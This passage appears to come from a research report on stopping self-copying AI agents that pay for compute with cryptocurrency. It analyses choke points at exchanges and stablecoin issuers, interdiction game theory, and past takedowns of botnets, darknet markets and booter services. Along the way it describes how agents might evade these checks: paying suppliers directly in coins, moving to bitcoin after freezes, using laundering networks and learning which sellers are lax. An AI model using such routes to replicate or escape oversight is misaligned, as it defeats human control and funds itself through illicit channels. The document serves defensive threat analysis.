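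That exchange deals with a business rather than with the agent. Suppose a GPU seller takes in $1 million a month in coins, including $1,000 from each of 100 agents. The exchange can see on the public ledger which wallets paid the seller, but not which of them belong to agents. If it refuses the seller's coins, it also hurts the customers who provide the other 90 percent of revenue. It could instead require the seller to check its customers, much as card networks make banks deal with bad sellers. Either approach works only if the exchange knows which suppliers serve agents and is willing to lose their business.

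Some suppliers can also put off selling their coins. An RTX 5090 that earns about $480 a month uses about 414 kilowatt-hours over that time at full power, which costs $62 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner with a job can pay this from their wages and keep all the coins. A data centre has to keep paying staff, lenders and chip makers, so exchanges have more influence over large GPU sellers than over thousands of individual owners.

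Criminals also spend many of their coins without converting them to cash. Recorded Future, a security company, estimates that ransomware operators made $6–7 billion over five years. It says much of that may never leave the blockchain, because the operators spend it on goods and services from other criminals. They still convert some to pay for their lifestyles. An agent has no personal expenses, so it could spend everything on servers and model access.

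### Where ransomware operators took their bitcoin

Huang and colleagues measured how much one group of criminals relied on a single exchange. They collected ransom addresses from victims' reports and by running ransomware on test machines. They then sent 0.001 bitcoin to each address they had obtained by running the Cerber and Locky ransomware, and watched where the operators moved it. If one transaction spends from several addresses, the same person normally controls them all, so the researchers could use these small payments to identify thousands of other addresses. They traced over $16 million in ransoms from 19,750 likely victims.

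Locky's operators sent 41 percent of the money that left their addresses, or $3.2 million, to the Russian exchange BTC-e. They typically held the coins for 1.6 days. Cerber's operators sent 6.8 percent of their outflow to BitMixer, a service that pools customers' coins to hide where they came from. The researchers could not trace coins through such a service or identify every other destination, so more of the money may have reached BTC-e indirectly. A transfer to an exchange does not prove that the operator sold the coins there.

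The Hacker News (2017), citing the Google talk, reported that criminals had cashed out more than 95 percent of ransom payments since 2014 through BTC-e. The 41 percent figure covers only one type of ransomware, but its total includes money whose destination the researchers could not identify, so it is the safer estimate of how much an exchange could have stopped.

### How few services receive most illicit funds

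Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that five services received 72 percent of the illicit funds sent to off-ramps in 2023, up from 69 percent in 2022, according to intelligentfin.tech's *Chainalysis research reveals cryptocriminals laundered US$22.2billion in 2023*. But the criminals spread the funds over more deposit addresses, which are like separate bank accounts at the same exchange. The *2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) found that money from scams, hacks, drug sales and other crimes on two large blockchains still converged on a few centralised services in 2025.

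The substitution model gives an idea of what these shares could mean for agents. Suppose that every new copy requires one sale of coins, that agents use the same services as criminals did in 2023, and that each of the top five services blocks 90 percent of the sales agents attempt there. Together, the five would block 65 percent of all agents' sales. With R₀ = 1.5, growth would stop if agents completed fewer than about 49 percent of the blocked sales elsewhere.

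Criminals seem to be finding other places to sell their cryptocurrency. Chainalysis reported in 2024 that over half of illicit funds still ended up at centralised exchanges, directly or indirectly (Decential's *Real World Crime Is Increasingly Coming On Chain to Launder Money*). But Crypto Briefing reported that the monthly volume had fallen from nearly $2 billion to about $780 million, and that brokers who did not check identities had emerged. By 2025, Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion, about a fifth of the laundering that Chainalysis could identify. In a chapter republished by Asia Times, Chainalysis says these networks took a growing share of the money from investment scams while exchanges' share declined, possibly because exchanges can freeze funds.

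All such figures depend on which wallets the tracing company recognises. An advisory on the Senate Banking Committee's website quotes two estimates for Chinese laundering networks, just over $16 billion from Chainalysis and more than $100 billion from TRM Labs, another tracing company. These networks do not completely replace exchanges. Some pay people for the use of their accounts at mainstream exchanges, so an exchange may have verified the account holder correctly without knowing whose money it is handling.

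### What happened after exchanges closed

Greek police arrested one of BTC-e's founders in July 2017, and the exchange shut down. A successor, WEX, opened within two months and took over many of its customers, but collapsed the following year. The closure gave investigators a chance to obtain BTC-e's customer records, which Huang and colleagues pointed out might link 41 percent of the Locky ransomware's outflow to real people. Ransomware still went on to earn billions after BTC-e closed.

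Sanctions on Garantex, another Russian exchange, had a similar result. The US Treasury sanctioned it in April 2022, but it kept operating until March 2025, when American and European authorities seized its websites and the stablecoin issuer Tether froze some of its wallets. In August 2025 the Treasury said that Garantex's employees had created a new exchange, Grinex, and moved customers' funds to it.

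Laundering services recovered even more easily. Huione, a Cambodian group, ran a marketplace that carried launderers' advertisements and held payments until both sides of a deal had done their part. Chainalysis found that after Telegram removed some of Huione's accounts, the vendors carried on without interruption through other marketplaces. Most had already been advertising on several.

Using such services can still be expensive. Chainalysis found vendors selling coins from crimes at discounts of 10 to 20 percent. If exchanges refused an agent's coins and it had to sell them at a similar discount, a copy earning $1,500 a month would receive $1,200 to $1,350. After paying $1,000 in rent, it would need about three to five months, instead of two, to fund another copy. Exchanges might considerably slow an agent's growth by refusing its coins, even if it always found another buyer.

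### Freezing stablecoins

A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed price, usually one dollar. The two largest are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. Each issuer controls the program that records who owns its tokens, so it can add any wallet to a list of blocked addresses. The owner of a blocked wallet still has its key but can no longer move the tokens. Bitcoin has no issuer, and the computers that run its network accept any payment with a valid signature. A defender who wants to stop stolen bitcoin generally has to wait until it reaches an exchange or another company that can freeze it.

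An attacker stole about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance on October 29, 2026. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), most of the money left within about 20 minutes. Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Tether's total later passed $1.5 billion. The attacker kept about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them.

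Estimates of the total frozen vary. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) puts it at about $2.7 billion, while Binance said roughly $3 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). Some of the frozen assets were not stablecoins. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) reports that the security council of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, moved stolen assets without the attacker's key. On some networks, a small group can take what a wallet holds, although Qu and colleagues' statement that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the protocol level is true of Bitcoin.

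Tether has frozen more than $7 billion in cases across 73 countries, according to 채 (2026), in *테더·트론·체이널리시스, 신고 기다리지 않고 트론 USDT 범죄자금 선제 동결한다*. On November 12, Tether announced a task force with Chainalysis and the blockchain TRON to freeze criminal funds before anyone reports them. The task force had no verified results at that point.

Without a report, an issuer has little reason to look at an agent's wallet. Binance noticed quickly that billions of dollars were missing, but nobody would miss the $1,000 an agent pays for a GPU. The issuer also has to act quickly. At the fastest laundering services Chainalysis studied, transfers above $10,000 took an average of 1.6 minutes in late 2025. Because the ledger is public, an issuer can still freeze stablecoins after they move to another wallet, but not after the holder has exchanged them for bitcoin.

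If an issuer identifies an agent, the damage from freezing its funds depends on whether its copies share a wallet. Qu and colleagues describe some agents whose copies do and others whose copies each have their own. Freezing a shared wallet could stop every copy from paying rent. With separate wallets, the issuer has to find each one, although payments from parent to copy on the public ledger would help it trace them.

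Mistakes are a serious risk because a freeze takes effect before the owner can object. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, notes that some of the wallets the issuers blocked did not belong to the hackers. An issuer looking for AI agents would have much weaker evidence than a record of stolen tokens, so it would probably freeze more innocent customers.

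Illicit transactions have shifted from Bitcoin to stablecoins despite the risk of a freeze. Stablecoins made up 84 percent of illicit transaction volume in 2025, compared with 15 percent in 2020, when Bitcoin's share was about 70 percent (Yellow's *Stablecoins Now Handle 84% Of Illegal Crypto Activity, Dwarfing Bitcoin* (2026)). Much of the 2025 volume came from sanctioned states (The Defiant's *Crypto Crime Hits Record $154 Billion as Sanctioned States Turn to Blockchain*), so it is a poor guide to what a small agent would choose. But an agent whose rent is priced in dollars has a similar reason to want a currency that holds its value.

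### Machine payments through x402

New payment protocols make it easier for software to buy things with stablecoins. The exchange Coinbase introduced one of them, x402, in May 2025 and named it after 402 ("Payment Required"), a web status code that websites had rarely used. When an agent requests a paid service, the seller's server replies with this code, a price and a wallet address. The agent signs a payment with its key and resends the request. The seller, or a company called a facilitator, checks the signature and submits the payment to a blockchain. The seller then delivers the service. The buyer needs neither a card nor an account with the seller.

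Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed for an agent that acts for a person, and it records what that person has authorised the agent to buy. It covers cards as well as stablecoins. Qu and colleagues cite both AP2 and x402 as examples of how machines could make payments without human involvement. However, x402 suits an independent agent better because the buyer only has to provide a valid payment.

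Companies can still intervene in an x402 payment. A seller can require the buyer to have an account, and a facilitator can refuse to process the payment. Coinbase's facilitator checks payments against sanctions lists, but sellers can use another facilitator or process payments themselves. Circle can usually freeze the buyer's balance, because most x402 payments use USDC. However, none of these companies has to know who the buyer is, and a sanctions list won't include a wallet that an agent has just created.

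The protocol was built for small purchases, such as a single request to a language model. An agent could use it to buy model access a few cents at a time without opening an account that the seller could close. The seller could block the agent's wallet, but a new one costs almost nothing. Renting a server is different because the seller has a continuing relationship with the customer and can watch what the machine does.

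### Identity rules in late 2026

The main international rule for exchanges is the travel rule. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets global standards against money laundering, extended it to cryptocurrency in 2019. An exchange that sends coins to another exchange must pass on the names of the sender and the recipient. FATF lets countries apply lighter requirements to transfers below $1,000, and the American threshold is $3,000. A month's rent for an A100 or H100 GPU is below the American threshold, but the exchange must still identify its own customers.

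The European Union has had no minimum since December 2024. When a customer moves more than €1,000 between an exchange and their own wallet, the exchange must also check that the customer controls the wallet. Exchanges that serve the EU need a licence, and the last transition periods for existing companies ended in July 2026. From July 2027, the EU will ban anonymous exchange accounts and coins designed to hide transactions.

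In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 sets rules for stablecoin issuers and takes effect by January 18, 2027. Issuers will have to run anti-money-laundering programmes, identify their customers and be able to freeze tokens when the law requires it. Foreign issuers must also be able to comply with US freezing orders if they want US exchanges to offer their tokens. However, an issuer's direct customers are mostly exchanges and trading firms, so identifying them would reveal nothing about an agent that received its tokens from someone else.

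None of these rules requires identity checks when one person's wallet pays another's directly. Transparency International U.S. (2026) notes that FATF's 2026 report on stablecoins highlights their misuse through such wallets. It also warns that many services call themselves decentralised but fail to meet their legal obligations, and that a gap in one country can affect others because the assets cross borders easily. The rules therefore cover agents that convert between coins and ordinary money much better than agents that only earn and spend coins.

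### Exchanges as the last checkpoint

The argument for relying on exchanges to stop criminals is that stolen coins are of limited use until someone converts them. After the Binance theft, TRM Labs' Ari Redbord said that recovering more of the money depended on finding it at exchanges in time, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026). TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) describes the Beacon Network, which lets exchanges share information faster than before by sending them the addresses of suspicious wallets in real time. If investigators identified an agent's wallet, every participating exchange could refuse coins from that wallet and from any supplier that kept accepting the agent's coins.

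This argument works best for large sums. The Binance attacker's $2.4 billion would rent 2.4 million A100s for a month, far more than anyone could rent unnoticed with cryptocurrency. A self-copying agent needs only one GPU at a time, so a few small sellers that accept cryptocurrency may be enough.

Exchanges also lose influence as more suppliers accept coins directly. In the earlier calculation, five exchanges that blocked 65 percent of sales would reduce R from 1.5 to 0.53 if no refused agent found another buyer. If agents bought half of their servers directly with coins, the same exchanges would prevent only 32 percent of new copies and R would be about 1.01, so the agents could keep spreading. They would also have a strong incentive to buy more than half of their servers that way.

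The exchanges could regain some of that influence through the suppliers, but current identity rules do not generally require them to ask whether a GPU seller checks its own customers. Such a requirement would mostly affect large sellers, which cannot hold their coins for long. Stablecoin issuers can freeze agents' wallets before anyone converts the money, provided they know which wallets belong to agents. If they did this regularly, agents could switch to bitcoin, but a fall in its price could then leave a copy with thin profits unable to pay its rent.

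## Opponents who reroute: interdiction games and the record of takedowns

An agent that switches from stablecoins to bitcoin after a freeze is taking the best route the defender left open. Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like military supply, call the defender's side of this problem interdiction. In an interdiction game, the defender first removes nodes or links within a budget, and the opponent then takes the best remaining route. Methods that rank which nodes to remove first from a fixed network don't account for the opponent's move.

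### The largest flow that gets through

Wood set out the standard problem in *Deterministic network interdiction* (1993). Each link i can carry at most uᵢ units, and removing it costs the defender cᵢ out of a budget B. Let xᵢ be 1 if the defender removes link i and 0 if not, and let yᵢ be the amount the opponent then sends along it. The defender's problem is

min over x [ max over y (total flow from source to destination) ]

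subject to

0 ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ(1 − xᵢ) for every link i

Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B

with as much flowing out of each intermediate node as flows in. The inner maximum is the opponent's best reply, and the defender looks for the removals that make this reply as poor as possible. To remove a company instead of a link, the defender can treat the company as a link with its own capacity.

Stopping all the flow with as few resources as possible is an easy problem. A cut is a set of links whose removal separates the source from the destination, and computers can quickly find the cut that takes the fewest resources to make. Royset and Wood (2007), in *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem*, trace this method to 1950s studies of rail traffic from the Soviet Union into eastern Europe.

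The problem becomes hard when the defender's budget is too small for a complete cut. The defender must then find the cut that will have the least capacity left once the budget is spent. If all links cost the same, the best choice within any one cut is to remove its highest-capacity links, but a big network can have too many cuts to check one by one. Royset and Wood note that, like breaking up a network with the fewest removals, the problem is NP-complete even with equal costs.

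This matters little for suppliers, because there are few of them. With 40 companies and a budget of three removals, a computer has only 9,880 combinations to try. It is much harder to find out how much each company could sell to agents, and how much more it could sell if a rival closed.

Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest-Path Network Interdiction*, studied an opponent who wants the shortest route instead of the largest flow. The defender can destroy links or lengthen them, and tries to make the shortest remaining route as long as possible. Length can stand for money, so this version also covers checks that raise an agent's costs without stopping it. Suppose a copy earns $1,500 a month and can rent a GPU through three routes, for $1,000, $1,100 or $1,600. Closing the cheapest route raises the copy's costs by only $100 a month, but closing the two cheapest leaves only the $1,600 route,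 which costs more than the copy earns.

### An example with payments and suppliers

In an invented example, agents can make up to 60 purchases a month by card and 40 with cryptocurrency. A large cloud can sell them 50 servers and takes only cards. A GPU market can sell 30 and takes both. Small hosts can sell 20 and take only cryptocurrency. With nothing blocked, the agents complete 100 purchases. The table shows how many they complete after the defender blocks one company or payment route, first with these capacities and then after the small hosts double their capacity to 40.

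| Blocked | Purchases at first | After the small hosts double |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | 50 | 70 |
| GPU market | 70 | 90 |
| Small hosts | 80 | 80 |
| Card payments | 40 | 40 |
| Cryptocurrency payments | 60 | 60 |

Blocking the largest supplier halves the number of purchases, but agents recover 20 of the 50 they lost once the small hosts expand. The substitution rate, which the earlier model held fixed, therefore rises from 0 to 0.4. Blocking card payments leaves 40 purchases even if the hosts add servers, because the agents have no other way to pay for the added servers. The best target is therefore the scarcest stage rather than the biggest company. With two removals, the defender could stop every purchase by blocking both payment routes, while blocking the two largest suppliers would leave 20 purchases at first and 40 later.

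This result depends on which capacities can grow. If the agents could also double their cryptocurrency payments to 80, they would complete 70 purchases without cards, as many as they would without the large cloud. New wallets cost almost nothing, so the limit on these payments is how many coins the agents can earn or buy. Before choosing a target, a defender should therefore estimate how fast each stage could expand.

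The small hosts' expansion is a third move, which Wood's game does not include. *An Iterative Security Game for Computing Robust and Adaptive Network Flows* (2019) analyses games with a third move, in which the network's user reroutes the flow after an attack.

### Secret moves and opponents who learn

In the games described so far, the opponent sees what the defender has removed before choosing a route. *2-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (Washburn and Wood, 1995) analyses a game in which an inspector watches one link while an evader tries to cross the network. Each link has its own probability of detection. If neither side knows the other's choice, both should choose at random, with carefully set probabilities.

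Suppose an inspector can watch only one of two routes at a time, and would catch 90 percent of agents on the first but only 30 percent on the second. An agent that knows which route is being watched takes the other and always gets through. If the choice is secret, the inspector should watch the first route a quarter of the time and the second the rest of the time. The agent then has a 22.5 percent chance of being caught on either route. The inspector spends more time on the route where inspection works worse because the agent would otherwise always use it. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (2013) applies this kind of randomization to a defender who removes network links.

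If the game repeats, the opponent can learn. In *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2025), an agent picks a path in each round while an adversary sets the length of each link. The agent learns only the total length of the path it took. Similarly, an agent that buys servers learns whether a purchase went through, but not what would have happened if it had tried to buy from another supplier.

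With good algorithms for such problems, the agent's total cost exceeds that of the best single path by an amount that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The average excess per round is therefore about a tenth as large after 10,000 rounds as after 100. Copies that share their results would get through these rounds faster. Learning can lead agents to a lax seller, but it does not help them if every route is expensive.

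A defender can also exploit the opponent's mistakes. In *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (2026), the evader sees the removals but relies on learned estimates of the other costs, while the defender knows both the estimates and the true costs. The defender can then steer the evader onto a route that costs more than the evader estimates. A seller that appears to ask no questions but reports its customers to investigators would be such a route. But the defender has to know what the agents believe, and the trick works less well once they have learned from it.

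### Epidemics in which healthy nodes rewire

Epidemic models with changing links describe a different kind of rerouting. In the 2006 model by Gross, healthy nodes drop links to infected neighbours and link to randomly chosen healthy nodes instead. Let w be the rate at which they drop each such link, divided by the recovery rate. An infected node starts with ⟨k⟩ links and has about ⟨k⟩e^(−wt) left after time t, so it has fewer chances to infect others. Averaging over a typical infection gives the threshold

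λc = w / [⟨k⟩(1 − e^(−w))]

As w approaches zero, the threshold approaches the usual 1/⟨k⟩. With six links per node, increasing w from 0 to 3 raises the threshold from 0.17 to 0.53.

This is the threshold for a new infection to invade. An established infection can persist at lower spreading rates because the healthy nodes have linked to one another, forming a dense cluster with its own hubs. In one simulation, on a network of 100,000 nodes and a million links, an infection persisted at about half the spreading rate needed to invade. Well-connected nodes also become more likely to link to each other, which makes targeted vaccination less effective. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues report that later models with temporary immunity, or with new links to any node instead of only healthy ones, behave similarly.

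In the model, healthy nodes rewire, which slows the infection at first, whereas agents looking for new suppliers rewire to keep spreading. The nodes also choose new neighbours at random, while an agent can compare sellers and anticipate the defender's next move. The model does not predict how well agents would cope with refusals, but it gives a reason to act early, because an infection that could not invade today's network might survive in one that has already adapted to it.

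### Control servers: McColo and Emotet

Police and companies have often removed hubs that criminals relied on, and the results show how real opponents reroute. McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included operators of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that take orders from control servers. Its two Internet providers disconnected it on November 11, 2008, after a *Washington Post* investigation. Clayton (2009) writes in *How much did shutting down McColo help?* that six major botnets lost their control servers, and that reports at the time put spam at as little as a third of its earlier volume.

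Estimates of the drop in spam after McColo was disconnected ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* puts it at about 60 percent and says the low estimates probably came from people who counted only the spam that had passed their first filters. Four days after the disconnection, McColo got back online through a reseller, and the botnets sent spam again for a few hours before the new provider cut McColo off.

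Spam was back to 80 percent of its earlier level by December 23, according to Symantec figures reported in *Spam Back to 80 Percent Pre-McColo* (Hines, 2008). *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) puts full recovery at about four months.

The botnet operators could rent new servers quickly. Many of their control servers had already moved to McColo from Atrivo, a host that had closed shortly before, and some were moving to Russia within days. But the hijacked computers kept trying to reach McColo's addresses, so Spamhaus expected that the operators would have to infect many new machines, which takes longer than renting a server. Most of the delay therefore probably came from rebuilding the botnets rather than replacing McColo. Martin reports that, in Google's view, spammers then began to build sturdier botnets and run them below full capacity to avoid attention.

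The action against Emotet, a botnet that other criminals paid to install their malware, went further. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over at least 700 of its servers, according to *Operation Reacharound* (Paganini, 2021). Police also used the botnet to remove Emotet from infected computers, so its operators could not reconnect to them from a new server.

Emotet was inactive for ten months. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* describes how another botnet, TrickBot, brought it back by installing it on computers that TrickBot already controlled. TrickBot had survived a takedown too. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point report that it lost 94 percent of its core servers in October 2020 but infected more than 140,000 victims over the next 11 months. Emotet might have remained inactive longer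 if police had shut down both botnets at once.

### Darknet markets

Darknet markets are hidden websites where vendors sell drugs and other illegal goods, mostly for cryptocurrency. ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues studied 24 closures in *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* (2020), using 133 million Bitcoin transactions from 2011 to 2019. Police had raided some of the markets, and the administrators of others had vanished with customers' money. Total trade recovered in nine days on average, with a median of three.

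Users who moved had typically traded about ten times as much as those who did not, so the closures drove away mostly light users. About two thirds of the users who moved went to the same market, usually the one with the most trade, so a new hub soon replaced the old one.

Police took advantage of this predictability in 2017, when Dutch police secretly took over one market, Hansa, before the largest market, AlphaBay, closed. AlphaBay's users moved to Hansa, where trade more than doubled within a week, and police then closed Hansa too. The Oxford Internet Institute estimated from buyers' reviews that total trade returned to its earlier level in less than a month.

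The vendors fared worse than that figure suggests. In *Lost in the Dream?*, van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) followed Hansa's vendors to the next market and found that few carried on as before. Many opened new accounts with no link to their old ones, giving up the reputation they had built. Unlike an ordinary closure, the secret operation had made their old identities dangerous to use.

Vendors can usually take their reputation to a new market. Fares reports in *an archetypal drug market* that after police closed the market Archetyp in June 2025, vendors reappeared on forums within hours. They used cryptographic signatures to prove to buyers who they were. Many moved to a market called Abacus, which struggled with the extra users and vanished within weeks, probably with its users' money. Fares argues that police should target the forums and identity proofs that help vendors regroup, because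 these survive when a market closes.

The closure of Hydra, a Russian-language market, in April 2022 had the longest effect. Darknet markets had taken in $2.6 billion in 2021, but Chainalysis put their 2022 revenue at only half that, as The Record reports in *Darknet market revenue plummeted to $1.3 billion in 2022*. Hydra still earned more than any other market that year, although it was open for only about three months. No rival of similar size existed, so its users had to wait for one to grow.

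TRM Labs described a faster recovery. Its *Eight Months After Hydra Shutdown* reported that twelve successors took in about 24 percent more in five months than Hydra had in the first five months of 2022. But Hydra was closed for nearly two of those months, so the successors' monthly average was about a quarter lower than Hydra's while it was open. By 2025, darknet markets were receiving nearly $2.6 billion a year, according to Chainalysis figures in MEXC's *Chainalysis Reports Highlights the Evolution of Illicit Activities in the Darknet Market*. The newer figures put the low point at around $2 billion, so the original drop may have been smaller than Chainalysis first estimated.

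Police have also begun to pursue former users of closed markets. Zorz (2026), in *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*, reports arrests across 14 countries between May 2025 and October 2026. Lahousse (2026) writes in *Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen* that police were looking for people who had used Archetyp and four other closed markets. It is too early to say whether the arrests have reduced trade.

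### Services that sell denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell such attacks for a few dollars, often to gamers who want to knock an opponent offline. In December 2018, police seized the web domains of 15 booters. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) describes one that was back among the million most popular websites three days later, on a domain its operators had registered in advance. The seizures took down the sites that sold the attacks but probably not the machines that carried them out.

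In *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues studied two larger rounds of seizures by combining four sets of attack data with records of visits to the seized domains.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Fall in attacks worldwide | 20–40% for about six weeks | No clear effect |

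Attacks often drop around Christmas anyway, so the table may overstate the effect of the first round. Nine of the 11 booters in the second round had already lost a domain in the first. The less committed operators had already quit, and those who remained were better prepared, typically having the new site running an hour after registering its domain.

Booters that quickly returned on new domains received 80 to 90 percent fewer visits there than on their old ones. Three quarters of the visitors to seized domains visited only one of them, which suggests that many customers knew of no other booter. Attacks still recovered, because the two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds, and many small new services made up the rest. Vu and colleagues conclude that closing suppliers may not be enough while demand persists.

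Police also tried to reduce demand. British police set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. An earlier campaign, in 2017–18, spent a few thousand pounds on Google ads shown to people in the UK who searched for booters. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, but the effect ended soon after the ads did. Because such warnings rely on fear of arrest, they might deter someone from releasing a self-copying agent, but there is no reason to expect them to deter the agent itself.

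### What makes a removal last

In these cases, removals lasted longer when the opponent had few substitutes or was slow to replace what it lost. Hydra's users had no comparable market to move to, while booters' customers had many other services. A booter needed only a new domain, which takes hours, but the botnets that lost McColo probably had to infect new computers, which takes months. A cloud account is therefore a poor target if an agent can open another in minutes. An identity that sellers accept is a better target, provided that they limit how often it can be used and that false identities are hard to get.

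Closing several routes at once also helps, because closing them one at a time gives the opponent time to expand the others. Emotet returned through a botnet that police had failed to shut down, and agents in the flow example keep buying unless the defender blocks both payment routes.

Finally, the defender has to repeat the action soon enough. In the research on spam payments, software sellers gave up only after a company pursued every new account they opened. To estimate how often a defender might have to act against self-copying agents, suppose a copy lasts three months on average and makes a new copy every two months, so R is 1.5. If the defender stops all new copies for six weeks, the population ends up about half the size it would otherwise have been, but then grows as before. To prevent long-run growth, six-week halts would have to cover a third of the time, with no more than 12 weeks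 between them. The two rounds of booter seizures were 20 weeks apart, and neither came close to stopping all attacks.

### Delay and cost without a lasting removal

Arguably, a defender does not need removals to last. An agent population stops growing when R falls below one, and delay or cost can achieve this even if agents eventually complete every blocked purchase. In the same example, if each new copy were delayed by a month, an agent would make one every three months instead of every two. R would fall from 1.5 to 1, even with a substitution rate of 100 percent.

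Extra costs also delay copying. The copy in the earlier examples earns $1,500 a month and pays $1,000 in rent, so it can fund another in two months. If checks added $125 to each copy's monthly costs, it would save $375 a month towards a first payment of $1,125, which would take three months, and R would again be 1.

The takedown record gives this argument some support. Nearly half of the booters in the first round never returned, and many darknet customers stopped buying after a closure, although in both cases others could have carried on. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the researchers who studied the seizures, considers it a success if booters become a niche service for committed criminals instead of an easy tool for teenagers.

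But the delay has to be long and affect every new copy. If agents replaced a supplier in 19 hours, as the booters replaced their domains, R would fall only from 1.50 to 1.48. The argument also depends on thin profits. A copy that earned $5,000 a month could pay for another in about a week, and to stop the growth the defender would have to add nearly three months of delay or $2,750 a month in costs. Neither delays nor charges at suppliers would slow an agent that runs on machines it has broken into.
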